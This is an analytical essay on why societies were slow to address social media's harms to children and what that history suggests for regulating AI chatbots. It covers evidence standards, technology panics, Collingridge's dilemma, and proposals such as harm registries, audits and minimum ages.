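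Companies could cut off researchers' access to data whenever they liked. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026), by a co-founder of Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning, lists several cases. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

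Bereaved parents had the same difficulty. Ian Russell's 14-year-old daughter Molly died by suicide in 2017. He had her phone, but technology companies took years to give the coroner data about her final months, according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*. The inquest eventually attributed her death partly to the effects of online content.

Chatbot companies also test their own products and ask the public to trust the results. There was little independent research to begin with. The British feasibility study, which 14 academics prepared in 2025, mostly left out AI chat apps because there was so little work to review. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes more than a decade of long-term studies and experiments on screens, but mainly one-off surveys, single-session studies and theory on AI. The review looked for harms, so it can't weigh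 them against benefits, but its description of the gap in evidence is still useful.

Researchers can reuse the designs of social media studies, but research on how AI affects children could still take as long. The Bradford trial of limits on teenagers' social media was announced in January 2026 (netwars, *In search of causality*, 2026), about 22 years after Facebook's launch. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, a comparable trial of chatbots would come in about 2044. Researchers will probably be much quicker, but a child who was nine at that release will turn 18 in about 2031.

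### Products that change faster than studies

The Facebook college study and the largest trial of chatbots and loneliness both examined versions of products that companies have since replaced. Matias says that digital products change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, so even company staff may not fully understand them at any one time.

Chatbots make this even harder because they give each user different answers. Consumer Reports notes that laboratory tests and population surveys tend to miss harms that personalised products cause to small groups.

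On the other hand, researchers can test a chatbot by sending it messages, without recruiting teenagers. They could send the same set of messages to every new version and publish the results within days. The test conversations would have to be long, because in the cases described in Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, safeguards worked early in a conversation but later failed.

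Studying features also helps, because they last longer than product versions. Endless scrolling has remained through many redesigns of Instagram. A chatbot's memory of past conversations, its flattery and its unprompted messages may also outlast any particular model, so a trial that switched off one of them could still be useful after the company replaced the model.

### The demand for proof before action

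British medical advisers in 2019 and the American National Academies in 2023 both concluded that the evidence did not establish that social media harmed children. These were reasonable judgements of the studies. The delay came from treating them as a reason to wait, even though proof was lacking partly because of who had the data and who paid for research.

Companies had an interest in encouraging the demand for conclusive evidence. Consumer Reports compares them with the makers of tobacco and flame retardants, who also cited a lack of such evidence. Matias says some technology executives have allegedly refused to put substantial money into safety research without causal evidence, while also declining to fund the work needed to produce it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a related habit among academic reviewers. They give most weight to randomised trials, whose results are often small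 or conflicting, and then conclude that people have overstated the problem, even though such trials can miss effects on a whole school.

Acting without proof has risks too. The UK government study warns that blaming technology for worsening mental health could distract from economic and social causes and lead to ineffective restrictions. *From social media to artificial intelligence* gives examples, including South Korea's midnight gaming curfew and China's three-hour weekly gaming limit, which one study found did not reduce heavy play. It also says Australia's government may have misread research that found social media use and life satisfaction affect each other.

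Legislators have mostly stopped asking for proof that chatbots harm the average child. California passed its companion chatbot law after individual deaths and before any large trial with children, and the states suing OpenAI mainly allege deception. A ban would face a higher standard. If American judges decide that it restricts teenagers' speech, they could block it for lack of causal proof, as one judge did with Utah's social media law.

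### The cost of leaving alone

Many parents disliked social platforms but let their children join because they would otherwise be left out. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), a working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025, estimated the monetary cost of this problem.

Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked how much students would need if all participating students at their university received the same request. Finally, they asked whether students would accept, or even pay for, a mass deactivation that included their own accounts. Students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could determine how much they were paid.

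| Average answer among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment needed if other participants also quit | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $28 | $10 |
| Share worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |

Students who had no account would have paid even more for everyone to leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. Many students used a platform because being the only one without it was worse, and the most common reason they gave was fear of missing out. Their continued use does not necessarily mean they benefited from the platform, although economists usually assume that it does.

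The amounts are uncertain because students put the chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would happen at only about 45%, but those who thought it more likely wanted it even more. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, which people can avoid without being left out socially. Users still valued these apps when everyone had to give them up together, so the method probably doesn't produce negative answers by itself. The participants were college students, but younger teenagers probably feel at least as much pressure from their friends.

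This cause applies only weakly to chatbots. A chatbot works just as well for a child whose friends don't use one, and a parent who doesn't allow an AI companion doesn't cut the child off from classmates. One family can therefore act on its own, and legislators can set limits without getting a whole group of friends to change together.

Schoolwork is an exception. If teachers mark essays against one another and other pupils use chatbots, a pupil who writes without help may get a lower grade while learning more. Like the students in the experiment, she might prefer that nobody used the product but still feel forced to use it. Schools can weaken this trap by having pupils write more of their assessed work in class. Companies could also create a social trap by adding group chats and shared characters to their chatbots.

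### Earlier panics

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with this case to explain why alarms about new media keep returning. Its title refers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder uphill for ever because it always rolled back down.

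In Orben's cycle, people become alarmed about a new technology and connect it with a problem of the day, as they connected comic books with juvenile crime in the 1950s. Politicians gain attention by sharing the alarm, then pass the question to scientists. The scientists have no general theory from the previous technology, so they start again by asking whether the new one harms children in general. Before they reach the more useful questions of which children it harms and which features are responsible, a newer technology appears and people start worrying about that instead.

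The cycle delayed the response to social media because researchers had to start again and people could point to past false alarms as a reason to dismiss the new one. In September 2020, ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* introduced fears about social media as the latest in a line that included earlier fears about books, bicycles and email. Instagram's own research on teenage girls became public a year later.

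Orben herself had argued that the cycle of panics holds back policies that would help. The history of panics is also weaker evidence than it seems, because by her account research rarely settled the old worries and people stopped asking. Parents no longer fear radio, but that doesn't show that Preston was wrong about every child she saw.

With AI, the memory of social media mostly encourages people to act sooner. *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, published on Jonathan Haidt's site After Babel, warns that this time nobody will be able to plead ignorance. Officials who regret acting late on social media may be more likely to act too soon on AI, or to copy rules that don't fit it. Virginia's technology commission, JCOTS, devoted part of its *2026 AI Chatbots Report* to lessons from social media policy. The last step in Orben's cycle remains a risk, because attention could move to AI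 just as results arrive from the first large trials of social media limits for teenagers.

### Commercial resistance

Social media companies had several ways to hold off regulation. Section 230 stopped many lawsuits early, the trade group NetChoice challenged state laws, and Meta kept its research private. Companies also favoured fixes that cost them little. After Frances Haugen testified in 2021, for example, Instagram and other apps added pop-ups suggesting that users take a break. *From TV to social media to "ambient" AI* (Jordan and Natarajan, 2024) compares this approach with the V-Chip, which a 1996 American law required in televisions so that parents could block programmes by their rating. The V-Chip did little to reduce what children saw, and nobody had first checked whether parents would use it.

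Another television rule from the same period worked better. It required each station to broadcast at least three hours of educational children's programmes a week, and the share of these programmes that researchers rated highly educational rose from 29% in 1998 to 49% in 1999. One in five programmes labelled educational still had no discernible educational value. The two cases suggest, but can't prove, that a minimum officials can count gives companies less room to avoid change than a tool parents must find and switch on.

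California's three-hourly break reminders for minors who use companion chatbots look much like Instagram's pop-ups, while ChatGPT's automatic teen version goes further.

Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to Section 230's protection than social platforms do. Their business models were also less settled in August 2025, when Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, urged regulators to act before companies had more to lose. By late 2026 OpenAI was showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users, according to Belli. If its advertising income comes to depend on how long people chat, OpenAI will have the same reason as Instagram to keep teenagers online.

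Politics may matter more than law. American states acted first on social media and are doing so again on chatbots, but the Trump administration opposes state rules. According to Bernstein, Congress came close to passing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation before the Senate rejected it. The ban would have blocked the states' AI rules with no federal law to replace them.

### What is different about chatbots

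An outside researcher can learn a good deal about a social media platform by creating accounts and recording what appears, but only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot. Belli notes that auditors may have to ask users to donate their chats, which is slow and skews the sample towards people willing to share them. Parents have a similar problem. Bernstein notes that posting on social media involves other people, who may notice that something is wrong, whereas a child can talk to a chatbot unobserved.

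A child's conversations with an AI chatbot are private, which makes harm harder to detect early, but they leave a written record that sometimes makes it easier to investigate afterwards. A family that obtains the chats after a crisis can see what the product told the child. A parent trying to reconstruct what a social media feed showed a child years earlier has much less evidence.

The benefits of AI are also easier to name, as Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Huamani and Ortutay. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) extends the argument to companions, which it says could help young users process emotions and explore their personalities safely. The evidence for this is much weaker than for tutoring, so legislators who treat companions and tutors alike risk banning useful tutors or allowing harmful companions.

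Existing rules don't fit chatbots neatly. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, observes that legislators designed age-check laws for services that host existing material. A pornography site can check age before showing its videos, but a general chatbot may help with chemistry at four o'clock and produce a sexual story at five, so a single check at the start only partly solves the problem.

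Adults are more alert to online harms than they were when Facebook opened. According to the UK government study, the share of British parents of 5-to-15-year-olds who thought the benefits of being online outweighed the risks for their child fell from 70% in 2007 to 58% in 2022. In 2025, 44% of American parents told Pew that social media was the worst single influence on teenagers' mental health, as After Babel reports. Officials and courts also have more experience. Hughes (2025), in *US regulators to use same playbook for battling social-media harms*, reported that regulators were treating chatbots as the next source of online harm to children and using the strategy they had used against social media. These changes probably explain much of the shorter delay in the table.

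### Sudden harms and slow ones

Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) divides the risks of AI companions into three layers. A chatbot may lack safeguards and encourage self-harm or engage in sexual talk with a child, its design may be addictive, and it may disrupt the social skills that children learn from one another. Most legislation deals only with missing safeguards, while the proposals that would cover children's social development amount to bans.

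Within two years of ChatGPT's release, a mother had sued Character.AI over her son's death. This is roughly what one would expect from the history of social media. A dangerous message has a date, a victim and a text that a lawyer can show to a jury. Depression and distraction took far longer to recognise as harms of social media, because no single event revealed them and each case had several possible causes.

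Dependence on a chatbot and the loss of a skill are both slow harms of this kind. Haidt told Huamani and Ortutay that he worries most about young people's attachment to chatbots and the "cognitive offloading" that happens when they leave their thinking to a machine. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that companions combine features of social media, games and personal devices with much greater intimacy, and so might amplify known harms or add new ones. These concerns are a reason to look for slow harms, but they are not yet evidence that such harms are common.

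Harms to children from AI would be easy to miss. Suppose a pupil has written every essay since age nine with a chatbot's help and never learns to organise an argument. Her marks may look normal, and if her classmates did the same, comparing her with them would not reveal the problem. Researchers would have to give her year group the same tests as one that left school before chatbots. They could do this for writing and mathematics, although pandemic school closures would make the results harder to interpret. Few schools have earlier measurements of friendship or patience.

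The quick responses in the table are therefore good evidence that societies notice dramatic chatbot failures faster, but they are little guide to how soon anyone would notice a gradual loss. Disputes over the design of social platforms took about 20 years to reach the courts, and disputes over the equivalent problem in chatbots could still take as long.

### Effects beyond children

The comparison is weaker for AI's effects on adults and on society. Child protection had unusual advantages. Both American parties supported it, parents campaigned for it, and the law already accepted that children need limits. Parents' campaigns and minimum ages would not protect an adult who becomes dependent on a chatbot, so society could take longer to recognise the harm.

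Some harms also lack an obvious victim. Consumer Reports gives the example of people who pay a higher price because of software but never learn what others paid, so they don't know they have a loss to sue over. Social media is a discouraging precedent. People have worried for years about its possible effects on polarisation, violence and democracy, but research on them is still inconclusive, so there is no date of recognition to compare with AI.

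Governments would notice a large cyberattack or a power grid failure at once, unlike the harms of social media to children. The history of Instagram provides almost no evidence of how well they would cope.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge described the underlying problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't yet know its effects. Once the effects are clear, the technology is widespread and "change has become expensive", according to the passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes this as a tension between the conditions needed to understand a technology and those needed to control it.

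Social media followed the pattern closely. In 2005 Facebook could have checked the ages of the first high school pupils to join without removing anyone. By 2025 Australia had to remove accounts that children and their friends already relied on. Collingridge thought late control was so difficult mainly because other things had by then come to depend on the technology.

Visits to pornography sites fell after Britain made age checks compulsory, which suggests that late control can still work. In 2020 Orben used an earlier British plan for such checks as an example of Collingridge's problem, because the plan required databases of sensitive information.

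Most American teenagers already use AI for schoolwork, so banning that use would be disruptive. Far fewer children use AI as a friend, so restricting companion chatbots would still cause relatively little disruption. Designers also know more than they did in 2004 about what notifications, streaks and endless feeds do to teenagers' habits.

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) advised decision-makers to assume they would be wrong and to prefer choices they could reverse, instead of relying on better forecasting. School phone rules are reversible, as New York showed when it dropped a ban and later brought one back. But if a law compels companies to collect every adult's identity document, repealing it would not undo a leak.

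### Proposals for acting sooner

Orben and Matias propose lowering the evidence that policymakers need before they start testing a remedy to a "minimum viable evidence" threshold. Panels of affected people or members of the public, or rapid "science courts" of experts, would set the threshold for each technology. It would fall if a company obstructed independent research or hid its safety tests, whereas today secrecy tends to delay regulation.

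The idea's main attraction is that it concerns when to begin testing and leaves open how much evidence a permanent law should need. Australia could have learned far more by introducing its age limit in some states a year before others, instead of nationwide on a single date. The weak point is the panels, because companies would lobby them and a frightening news story could lead them to lower a threshold for the wrong reasons.

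Orben and Matias propose public registries that would collect reports of harm as they happen, modelled on the schemes for reporting car crashes and polluted waterways. They also suggest adding information about AI to existing records such as death registers. Consumer Reports would use the reports to keep a "Bad if True" list of possible harms. Scientists would use the list to decide what to study first, and designers to decide what to fix, though a listing would not mean that a harm was confirmed. Entries would move up or down the list as evidence arrived. The idea comes from a chemical industry list that ranks substances by their potential for harm, which gives manufacturers a reason to develop safer ones.

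A registry would probably have brought the sexual role-play on companion apps to light sooner. It could not show how common a problem is, because it would record complaints but not the number of users without problems. News coverage would also influence what people report, as happened with "Facebook depression". Slow harms would rarely be reported, since a teenager who has gradually stopped seeing friends has no incident to describe.

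Belli wants outside audits modelled on European food law. That law defines safe food, businesses must meet the definition, and inspectors take samples. By contrast, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, rely mainly on companies' own assessments. A company chooses the method, defines harmful behaviour, runs the test and publishes the result, and nobody else confirms it.

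Food is easier to sample than chatbots, because one tin from a batch is much like the next. An auditor would need to hold long conversations with a chatbot through test accounts set up as teenagers, and repeat them after each major update. Reading real children's chats would give a truer picture, but those chats are very private. Audits would be best at finding missing safeguards. They could also check for designs that encourage dependence, if legislators could agree on how to define them.

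The Oxford group wants to fix the research first. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Karen Mansfield and her colleagues propose a shared set of measures, a ranking of harms by severity, and reviews that researchers update continuously. Users could also donate their own data, since the law in Britain, California and Japan entitles them to a copy. The group rejects general age and time limits. It would start by observing and interviewing children to find out how they use AI, and run large experiments later.

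Their plan would avoid many of the errors that made the dispute over social media hard to settle, such as treating all screen time as one thing. But studying a technology in sequence takes years, and it depends on cooperation that the group says companies have offered only in "vanishingly rare cases". Two members of the group declared that they were contributing to a research collaboration with Meta, so they know how uncommon such access is, though the collaboration doesn't invalidate the proposals. Orben and Matias share many of the group's worries about weak evidence, but they would test remedies while the basic research is still under way.

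Because scientific agreement can take decades, Haidt wants society to assume that technologies that radically change childhood are harmful until the companies behind them show that they are safe. Brookings similarly points to medicines, whose makers must prove safety before selling them.

Precaution is the only one of these proposals that would prevent a slow harm before anyone could measure it. But while a drug trial can follow patients for a defined illness, no company could show in advance that ten years of talking to a chatbot leaves a child's friendships unaffected. Requiring such proof would keep new products from children almost indefinitely. Orben objected in 2020 that precaution tends to count a technology's harms and ignore its benefits. This is a strong objection to banning tutoring chatbots but a weaker one to delaying access to AI boyfriends, which have little proven benefit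 for a 12-year-old. Bernstein suggests that a minimum age for companions could be temporary, which would also meet Collingridge's test.

ITIF prefers narrow safeguards. Besides crisis referrals and its child flag, it recommends labels on paid content in chatbot answers, standards for chatbots that offer professional services, teaching children about AI, and parental controls over rewards and flattering language. These measures would reduce some of the danger while still letting children use chatbots as tutors, and governments could easily change them. The labels on paid content would be worth having soon, before sponsored advice becomes normal in conversations that children treat as private.

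But most of ITIF's safeguards deal with harms that someone can spot, and the rest rely heavily on parents, who can't limit a dependence they don't know about. The V-Chip failed partly because it assumed parents would use it, and few teenagers used Instagram's safety tools in early tests. Jordan and Natarajan recommend finding out whether families will use such controls before making them law. For chatbots, that would take a trial of a few months, with a comparison group and usage records the companies already hold.
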